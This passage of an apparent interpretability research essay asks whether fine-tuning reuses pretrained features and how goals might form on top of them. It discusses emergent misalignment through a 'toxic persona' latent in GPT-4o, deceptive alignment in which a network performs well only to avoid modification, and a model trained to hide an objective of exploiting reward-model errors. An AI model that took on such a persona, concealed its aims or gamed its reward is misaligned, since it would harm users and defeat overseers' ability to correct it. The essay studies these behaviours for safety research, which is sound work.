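| Model | Backtracking probability, confidence direction | Backtracking probability, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
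| Qwen 3 32B | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the direction built for that purpose, while the commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. A simple explanation is that the model uses one confidence feature both to produce the rating and to choose between stopping and checking again. The commitment direction would then act later in the computation that leads to that choice.

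A feature for confidence would plausibly help a base model predict text, since uncertain writers hedge and change their minds. But Cheng and colleagues tested only reasoning models, so they did not show that the direction predates fine-tuning, and nobody has checked whether it matches the direction Ward's group found. The rank correlation between stated confidence and whether the model stopped was weak, at 0.15.

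### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training on wrong advice in eight fields, using 6,000 questions for each. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

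To find out what had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the base model's activations on pretraining text. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and picked the 1,000 latents whose average activation rose most. They then steered with each latent and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

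Latent 10, called the "toxic persona", had the strongest control over misalignment. On pretraining-style text, it activates most on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it activates strongly on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), especially those in which the model is told to play a character. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this latent produced malicious answers in the style of a comic villain. Steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment.

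The latent's activation separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It was already higher when 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many personas, meaning characters with consistent traits but not necessarily goals. Strengthening a persona that gives bad advice makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, which lowers the loss. The persona's other traits then appear in answers on other subjects.

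The experiment shows that the latent existed in the base model and can increase or decrease misalignment, but the main text includes no test of whether it still helps the fine-tuned models predict the speech of unpleasant characters. The conclusion is also limited because the autoencoder learned its dictionary from the base model. Wang and colleagues note that their fine-tuning was brief, and that longer training might require other tools.

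Steering the original GPT-4o was enough to produce the bad behaviour, so the parts of the network that turn the persona into malicious answers were already there. Fine-tuning mainly made the persona latent active in a new situation, the assistant's own replies. The persona therefore resembles an enzyme that a promoter mutation brings into a new tissue. In Llama, however, steering the base model along the backtracking direction had no visible effect, which suggests that fine-tuning created or strengthened a component that responds to that direction. This is more like a tissue beginning to depend on an enzyme it already contains.

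### Replications and a rival explanation

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of answers misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice. The harmful advice strengthened latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened latents for refusal and for the assistant's identity.

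About a fifth of the selected latents could produce misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, steering one latent for jailbreak personas made 62% of answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning did. In three models, steering random latents from among the 200 that had changed most produced average misalignment of 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the selected latents, so steering in general does not cause the effect.

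A latent that can cause misalignment is not always the one that fine-tuning relied on. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the latents that best produced misalignment failed to remove it from the fine-tuned models across all three subjects. A convincing experiment therefore has to steer in both directions, to produce misalignment and to remove it.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated the causal latents, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents, which apparently reflect the latents' original use, did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This may be because the documents lacked the question-and-answer form that would connect the persona to the assistant's replies.

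Changes to the assistant's usual features also seem to contribute to misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the latents that fine-tuning on bad advice had weakened most. The one that fell most responds to explanatory writing on the web and, in chats, to the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Turning it back up brought misalignment below 1% in all the fine-tuned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Turning down such latents in the original model made it misaligned only to a limited extent. The latent looks like a feature for explanatory prose that chat training put to use in the assistant's voice, but the experiment did not measure whether it still helps predict explanatory prose.

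Minegishi and colleagues proposed a rival explanation that doesn't involve personas. They suggested that training on bad answers strengthens some features and, through interference, nearby features in the crowded activation space, including toxic ones. On this view, the toxic features need not have helped the model fit the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) objects that their derivation is an intuition unsupported by measured gradients, and that it assumes the same dictionary of features fits the model before and after fine-tuning.

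In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo et al. (2026) trained a model to give bad advice in only one field, but they had to add a penalty on changes in its output probabilities. General misalignment had a lower loss than this narrow solution, was more robust to perturbation and had more influence on predictions for pretraining text. The lower loss favours Wang's explanation, since general misalignment helps fit the training data. A direct test would hold the toxic latent at its original level during fine-tuning. If the model then learned the bad advice more slowly or less well, that would show that the latent helps training and is not just a by-product.

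### Whether the old use survives

Ward's group, Wang's group and Vetter's replication did not test the old use. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) made the closest check in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, a study of attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They added misleading cues such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, and models often switched to the wrong answer. In three of the five models tested, resetting the outputs of eight heads to their values without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads.

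Most of the pretrained models already followed cues in plain text, but this was hard to see in the chat format because they rarely answered correctly there. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations with no cues. It then followed cues in the chat format at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. The eight heads from Meta's chat version of Llama accounted for 54% to 73% of the switches.

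Another experiment tested whether fine-tuning had rewritten the heads. Copying the base model's weights for these heads into a fully tuned model barely changed how often it followed cues, so the difference between the models probably lies in the heads' inputs. Copying a tuned model's early layers into the base model did make it follow cues more often, which shows that copied weights can change behaviour in this set-up.

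Gupta and colleagues checked the old use by comparing each base model with its tuned version in plain text, on questions that both answered correctly. Tuning lowered cue-following in four of six models. It raised cue-following in OLMo-2, though that increase was not significant when they scored the generated text. The old use therefore seems to have weakened in most of these models. The comparison measured only behaviour, so it does not show how much the eight heads still contribute in plain text. The old and new uses are also the same job in two formats, so the result is weaker evidence about a feature that gains a different job.

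Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found clearer damage. After harmful fine-tuning, models from four families gave more extreme answers when asked to play characters, and they answered less consistently when a question was repeated in the same role. In Qwen3-235B, activations for different characters also spanned fewer dimensions than in the original model or in one fine-tuned on harmless data. A base model needs to tell characters apart to predict what each will say, so harmful training seems to have weakened the ability that supplied the toxic persona. The study measured how well models distinguish characters in general, so it doesn't show whether any one latent kept its old use.

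### Stable activations and shifting latents

Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning changes much more than a few features. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned Google model. Each copy learned one skill, either logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests or calling software tools. Chopra compared each copy with the original in its raw activations and in the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on the original, which had about 262,000 latents. In the table, a cosine of 1 means no change in direction.

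| Task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, latents | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that stable activations hide a large change in meaning. The autoencoder may account for part of the gap between the stable activations and the changed latents. For example, if the original activation vector is (3, 4) and the fine-tuned one is (4, 3), their cosine similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, which matches the lowest raw value in the table. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have readings of 5 and 4.8 for the original vector, but 4.8 and 5 for the fine-tuned one, so the stronger latent would switch.

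The autoencoder sets any reading below a learned threshold to zero. If the threshold for both latents is 4.9, the latent activations are (5, 0) before fine-tuning and (0, 5) after it. Their cosine is 0, although the vector has turned by only 16°. The model's meaning has changed if the two latents stand for different concepts, but very little has changed if they are two parts of one concept, which large dictionaries often produce. Chopra does not report a comparison with random changes of the same size or with an autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned model, either of which would help to distinguish these cases.

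The raw cosine, by contrast, can miss a change. Activation vectors in a language model usually share a large common part whatever the text, which keeps their cosines high even if a smaller, more informative part has changed.

The latent results are still not entirely an artefact. Refusal training changed the raw activations at layer 22 slightly less than tool-call training did, but it changed the latents far more. The effect on the latents therefore depends on the kind of change as well as its size, although the tool-call test used only 13 examples.

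Chopra also reports that fine-tuning on tasks that involve no code disturbed features for code. At layer 22, these made up 40% of the affected features in the logical-inference model. But the method listed only the ten most affected features for each main direction of change, and this case had one such direction, so the 40% is four features.

Crosscoders, which cover both models, can pick out features that only the fine-tuned model has, but the standard version tends to find too many. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that its sparsity penalty can make a concept look unique to the fine-tuned model when both models have it. Crosscoders trained with a rule that avoids this problem still found latents specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. These latents are better evidence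 that fine-tuning can add features than Chopra's drift is.

### Learning a new feature beside the old ones

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that a small network can learn a new feature during fine-tuning without losing its old ones. The correct answer for an input *x* is a sum over *m* + 1 features:

*y* = Σ ReLU(*x* · *w*ᵢ\*)

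Each *w*ᵢ\* is one feature's direction. Pretraining has already given the network *m* neurons with the right directions. One more neuron has tiny random weights of size α, and fine-tuning has to turn it towards the missing direction.

The pretrained features survive because small neurons turn faster than large ones. When the output weights adjust much faster than the hidden ones, a neuron's direction changes at a rate proportional to 1/|*w*|². A spare neuron of size 0.01 turns about 10,000 times as fast as it would at size 1. As α approaches zero, the spare neuron turns to match the missing feature while the pretrained neurons stay still. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions and does not depend on *m*. That many examples are not enough to learn all the features from a random start.

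Before the spare neuron has learned its direction, the output weights of the pretrained neurons move away from their correct values, which partly compensates for the missing feature. They return to those values once the spare neuron has learned the new feature. A researcher who stopped training early would see old features serving a new purpose, although the final network has a separate feature for it.

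The proof depends on favourable conditions, including normally distributed inputs, feature directions at right angles to one another, and a spare neuron, comparable to the spare gene copy that duplication provides. A large language model that holds its features in superposition may have no such spare capacity. The proof also requires the fine-tuning task to use every old feature, so that errors in those features raise the loss. Boursier and Flammarion warn that training all the layers at the same rate can substantially alter the pretrained features.

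### Selecting what the base model already holds

The surface alignment hypothesis is the widely held view that fine-tuning on example answers mainly brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites as support the finding that about 1,000 examples can be enough to turn a base model into a well-behaved assistant. Studies of individual mechanisms also support this view. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism for tracking objects in a text, and another, on mathematics, in which it mostly rearranged connections between existing components.

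Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, make the strongest version of this case. For each input, they subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, then split the difference into an average over all inputs and a remainder. For example, if fine-tuning changes the activations for three inputs by (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 0), the average change is (4, 0). Its squared length is 16, which is 96% of the mean squared length of the three changes (16.7).

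Gröger and colleagues studied models adapted with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, the average update, which is the same for every input, accounted for 83% of the change. When they kept only this part of the update, the models retained 85% of what they had gained. Removing it still left 61% of the gain, so the part that varied with the input could also produce much of the improvement.

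Gröger and colleagues then trained only one constant vector for each layer and added it to the activations for every input. Average accuracy rose from 0.620 to 0.746. LoRA reached 0.745, but on one model it trained more than 200 times as many parameters. The vectors are the same for every question, so the original model must compute any difference between the answers. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and that the vectors select it.

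Gröger and colleagues' own controls show that a constant vector can do more than select abilities the model already has. Two of the tasks used an arbitrary letter cipher and a made-up table of words, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Constant vectors learned these tasks as well as LoRA did, so they must have stored new information. Gröger and colleagues argue that the original model still supplies the ability to use a table. They count an ability as already present only if the vector also works on inputs that were not in its training data.

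Pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, provide better evidence. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could teach the model to answer in 40 to 42 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while a constant vector worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the vector worked for 38 to 41. Whether fine-tuning selects an ability or builds one therefore seems to depend on how much pretraining the model has had.

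These results also complicate the backtracking experiment. Ward and colleagues inferred that the reasoning model uses their direction differently from the base model because steering the base model with it never produced backtracking. But they calculated the direction from averages, and Gröger and colleagues found such directions much less effective than trained ones. Across the nine behaviours in Gröger and colleagues' study, the best calculated direction scored 0.17 for instruction following, compared with 0.68 for a trained vector. Training a constant vector to make the base Llama model backtrack would be a better test. If it worked on new problems, the base model would already have the reader, and fine-tuning would mainly have had to activate it. If it failed while LoRA succeeded, the case for a new reader would be much stronger.

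## Whether a goal can be built on a representation that has other uses

In the fine-tuning experiments, an existing feature came to affect a new behaviour, such as writing "Wait" and trying another approach. A goal has a larger role because it determines which of several actions a system takes, based on what each would lead to.

### What turns a concept into a goal

A historian can know in detail what Napoleon wanted without sharing his goals. A commenter in *If you want counterarguments, here's one good place to look*, an online discussion of scepticism about AI risk, says that a language model, like many people, could understand consequentialism (the view that results make acts right or wrong) without having a consequentialist goal.

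A concept becomes a goal when three conditions hold:

- **Choice depends on it.** The part of the network that selects actions reads the concept, so changing the concept's activation changes the choice.
- **It ranks outcomes.** The network applies the concept to what each option would lead to and favours the options that score higher.
- **It works across situations**, including those where the usual behaviour no longer brings about the usual result.

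Ranking outcomes is the hardest condition to establish. Suppose a chatbot has a feature for "the user is upset". If the feature responds to the user's message and makes consoling words more probable, the chatbot has a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. The score of each possible reply *a* is then

score(*a*) = *w*ₐ × *f*(present situation)

where *f* is the feature's value and *w*ₐ is a weight that training has set for that kind of reply. If the chatbot instead estimates how upset the user would be after each reply, and prefers the reply with the lowest estimate, the score is

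score(*a*) = −*f*(predicted situation after *a*)

Both chatbots console most people, but only the one that predicts the result of its reply will stop when a user hates being consoled. It can also score kinds of replies that training never covered, for which the other chatbot has no weight.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search for ways to do so. The paper also distinguishes the objective a system uses internally from its behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from what it does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to act like a bottle cap, so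 behaviour that fits an objective is weak evidence that the system represents one.

### Three routes

Suppose a model has learned a feature for "this person is satisfied" in pretraining, which helps it predict reviews and thank-you letters. Fine-tuning then rewards the model when users rate its answers highly. Training could turn this feature into a goal in three ways.

A model could start using its feature for satisfaction to choose actions, without any change to the feature itself. It would still use the feature to predict thank-you letters, and would also favour answers that it expects to satisfy the user.

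Training could make a feature active in new situations while the later parts of the network that already use it stay the same, as seems to have happened with the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. This would produce a goal only if those parts already ranked outcomes. Pretraining may build some that do, since a model can more easily predict what a scheming character in a novel will do next if it can work out which action would serve the scheme. If the feature for the character's aim then became active in the assistant's own replies, the same parts could rank outcomes by that aim there too. The persona experiments did not test for this.

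Training could change the feature so that it represents whatever earns high ratings, such as length or flattery. The feature might then serve as a goal, but it would be less useful for predicting the text of thank-you letters.

Researchers could tell these routes apart by exchanging layers between the original and fine-tuned models. If the original early layers and the fine-tuned later layers together produced the new behaviour, fine-tuning probably added a component that reads the feature. If the reverse combination produced it, fine-tuning probably changed when the feature is active. If fine-tuning rewrote the concept, the feature's direction would change.

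### Why reuse might be the shorter path

A small calculation shows why gradient descent might favour a concept that already exists. Suppose a network chooses between answers A and B, and only A earns a reward of 1. The concept applies to A and not to B. Let *u* be the strength with which the network computes the concept, and β the weight with which action selection reads it. A's advantage in score is *z* = β*u*, and the network chooses A with probability

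*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The expected reward is *P*, and it rises with each part at the rates

∂*P*/∂β = *P*(1 − *P*) × *u*

∂*P*/∂*u* = *P*(1 − *P*) × β

If pretraining has already built the concept, *u* is 1. With β close to 0, *P* is about 0.5 and its slope with respect to β is 0.25. If the network has neither part, and *u* and β both start at 0.01, each slope is only 0.0025, because each part has almost no effect without the other. The two parts speed each other up as they grow, but raising *z* to 1, where the network chooses A 73% of the time, still takes about 4.3 times as long as it does when the concept already exists and is held fixed.

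Hubinger and colleagues make a general version of this argument. Gradient descent adjusts each weight as if the others were fixed, so parts of a network that need fewer other parts to develop first tend to appear earlier. They conclude that a network will probably pursue proxies, which are features that accompany the reward during training, before it pursues the intended objective. Suppose every door in an agent's training mazes is red. Seeking red things earns the agent as much reward as seeking doors, and if it can already recognise red but not doors, it will probably learn to seek red first. By this argument, a goal is likely to reuse a concept the network already has, but that concept may be the wrong one.

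Proxies can also save computation. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip that reasoning.

In a long training run, a network may still learn a new feature almost as easily as it reuses an old one. Starting both parts a hundred times smaller only about doubles the time a new concept needs. In Boursier and Flammarion's proof, a small spare neuron turns quickly towards a missing feature while the old features stay in place. Reuse should therefore matter most when fine-tuning is short or the network has little spare capacity.

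The concept's old uses protect it only while training still covers them. The slope for *u* is proportional to β, so training pushes harder on the concept when the reader is stronger. If training no longer covers the old uses, attaching a new reader could gradually rewrite the concept.

### Pointing into a model of the world

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a network that already pursues its own objective could come to pursue the one its developers train it on. Training could adjust the network's objective directly. Or information about the training objective could enter the network's world model, which is its internal representation of how its surroundings work, and training could then change the network's own objective to "point to" that information. The network would then use the same knowledge both to predict and to choose. The paper also describes deceptive alignment, in which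 a network has this knowledge but keeps a different objective, and performs well in training only to avoid modification.

Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes how a pointer might form. His example is an agent that learned to go right in the video game CoinRun because the coin was always at the right-hand edge. If training then moves the coin around, the agent may develop a rough coin detector instead. Once its improving world model represents coins more accurately than the detector does, a circuit that takes its target from the world model would earn more reward, and gradient descent would gradually shift action selection to that circuit.

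The pointer also has to pick out the right thing. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, which fails if it sees a person first. A model's pointer might pick out what a particular person says, or what anyone sitting in that person's chair says. The two agree on most training data, and training can correct the pointer only where they differ. Hubinger thinks correcting it would be a long process and that deceptive alignment is more likely. He assumes that training will eventually be demanding enough to make a network represent its objective fully, and he had no experiment on pointers to support his argument.

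In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth describes a deeper difficulty, which is that human values mostly concern things people infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. Some inferred things, such as trees, correspond to patterns that a very different mind would also recognise. Others, such as ghosts, may correspond to nothing, and it is unclear what would satisfy someone who wants ghosts to be happy. People also want strangers to actually be happy, and would not settle for mistakenly believing it.

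A goal built on a feature can score outcomes only by the feature's estimate. If the "satisfied" feature also responds to sarcastic thanks, outcomes with sarcastic thanks will score well. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. On this view, an approximate version of someone's values is almost never good enough.

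Whether a goal can be built on an imprecise feature depends on the kind of error. Suppose 1,000 options have real values drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the feature's readings add an independent error of the same size. The option with the highest reading will score about 4.6 on average, but its real value will average only about 2.3, compared with about 3.2 for the best option. Choosing by the feature loses some value but is still far better than choosing at random, which would average 0.

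Now suppose that the only errors are rare and large, with one option in 500 rated 20 points too high. Among 1,000 options there is an 86% chance of at least one such error, and the network will choose that option regardless of its true value. Adversarial examples suggest that network features make some errors of this kind.

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes that researchers themselves connect the network's internal concept for the desired target to the general search process that the network uses to solve problems. They would first need to find both. Wentworth expects that they would probably have to express the target as a combination of the network's own concepts, because no single concept would match it. He would not rely on the method for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

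Commenters on the post disputed whether trained networks contain such a search, because efficient problem-solvers use shortcuts and many shortcuts suit only one goal. The chess engine Stockfish's rules for judging whether a move is likely to win would be little help in a game whose aim was to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for other goals too. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a target is a useful guide for any target. If he is right, a single new reader could give a network a new goal, but if most shortcuts are specific to one goal, training would have to change much more of the network.

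Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed to explain human values, does not need a single search or objective. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, describes values as influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. When a friend's smile triggers a person's reward system, it strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend. Each influence, or shard, then favours plans of its own kind when the situation activates it. If goals form this way, reuse is normal, because reward can only strengthen thoughts the learner can already have. We would also expect goals to operate in some situations and not in others.

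### The maze agent and its cheese

Turner also supervised *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a study of an agent whose behaviour depended on its situation in this way. The agent is a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. It takes an image of the maze as input and chooses one move at a time. During training the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was somewhere else, the trained agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

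In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner fork at some square, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The straight-line distance between the cheese and the fork helped predict the choice even when the model controlled for walking distance. This suggests that seeing the cheese nearby draws the agent towards it, however long the walk.

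One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that works like a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels were active at the position of the cheese. To test their effect, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the position of the cheese.

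Next, the researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of these channels, to +5.5. The agent often went towards the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured the effect with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead straight to the target, which makes long and short paths comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes the average was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. On a ten-step path, those averages would give the agent a 1.3% and 2.6% chance, respectively, of making every move correctly. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

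The channels that Mini and colleagues describe as representations of a goal may be closer to a belief about where the cheese is. Telling a commuter that her bus stop has moved changes where she walks, but not where she wants to go. When the researchers also subtracted from the activations the difference that the presence of cheese makes, the agent sought the cheese much less, and in many mazes it behaved as if it could not see any. Adding the same difference did not change how strongly it pursued the cheese. Both results make sense if the difference carries the information that cheese is present, which the agent already has whenever it can see the cheese.

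The agent meets the condition that its choices depend on the concept, and partly meets the condition that the concept works across situations. The experiments do not show that the network compares the results of different moves, since a learned tendency to move towards nearby cheese could produce the same behaviour. They also cannot show that training reused a concept, because Langosco and colleagues trained the network from scratch on mazes and its cheese-tracking channels had no earlier use.

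Later work on a different agent found better evidence of planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They could read from its activations where it was going to move and push boxes, and they changed its behaviour by editing these plans. Representing the effects of future moves is a large part of ranking outcomes. But this agent also had no pretraining, so the study doesn't show whether training can build a goal on a concept that has another use.

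### A model with a hidden objective

Language models provide a closer test, because they learn facts for one purpose and can then use them for another. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model an objective that it would not reveal, which was to exploit errors in the reward models that score answers during fine-tuning. They first trained it on invented documents about these errors, such as a supposed liking for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit other errors that the documents described but that training had never rewarded.

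This generalisation is the result most relevant to reuse. Training on the documents taught the model facts, much as pretraining does. Further training connected some of those facts to its behaviour, and the connection extended to the rest. Learning a separate habit for each rewarded error would not have produced this result. The model seems to choose its answers partly from what it has learned about reward models' preferences, which is close to the pointer that Hubinger and colleagues described.

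Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. The fourth could only send the model prompts. The other three could also examine its weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and searches of the training data. Some of the autoencoder latents they found were active on text about reward models' biases.

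Such a latent helps an investigator guess the objective, but it might represent the target that the model's choices depend on, or it might only indicate that the topic is relevant. To find out which, researchers would need to change the latent and measure whether the model's choices shifted across many different tasks. They would also need to check whether the model still used the latent to answer factual questions about reward models, as it should if one representation serves both purposes.

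### A disposition or a goal

Many of the results from language models could be explained by a disposition as well as by a goal. Steering a model towards the toxic persona makes it write like a villain, but it can do that without working out which answer would cause the most harm. The backtracking direction changes how often a model reconsiders its work, but there is no sign that the model is aiming at anything.

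Some researchers doubt that language models have goals in the sense used here. Hubinger said in his talk that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, appeared to do only world modelling, although he thought fine-tuning could change this. A commenter on Wentworth's proposal expects future systems will not rely on general search either, because comparing huge numbers of plans takes too much computation. Such a system might consider ten plans and choose the best, but most of its ability would lie in producing those ten.

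One reply is that choosing the best of ten plans still involves ranking outcomes. A goal used only to make that choice could matter a great deal if the plans differ in their consequences. Marks and colleagues' model is also hard to describe as a collection of habits, because it acted on errors that training had never rewarded. A sceptic can answer that the model learned one broad habit, to write whatever the documents say reward models rate highly, and that it never predicts what score an answer will get.

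An experiment could distinguish between these views by changing what the model has learned about results without rewarding any new behaviour. Researchers could train the model on further documents reporting that reward models now mark down recipes with chocolate. They would need a comparison model that learned to add chocolate through reward alone, without seeing the original documents. The table gives the predictions for this test and two related ones.

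| Change | If the model has a disposition | If the model has a goal |
|---|---|---|
| New documents report that reward models now dislike chocolate | It keeps adding chocolate | It stops |
| The usual behaviour can no longer raise the score, but an unfamiliar one can | It repeats the usual behaviour | It switches to the unfamiliar one |
| Researchers raise the feature only where the network represents the result of one option | Its choice does not change | It chooses that option more often |

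The document test is the easiest to run, but a network with only a broad habit of following whatever the documents report would also pass it. Editing the feature for a single predicted result is the most decisive test, because a disposition does not use predicted results. It is also the hardest, because researchers would first have to find where the network represents the results of its options. If the edit worked, they could remove the same feature and measure the loss on ordinary text about reward models to learn whether the goal shares its representation with the older use.
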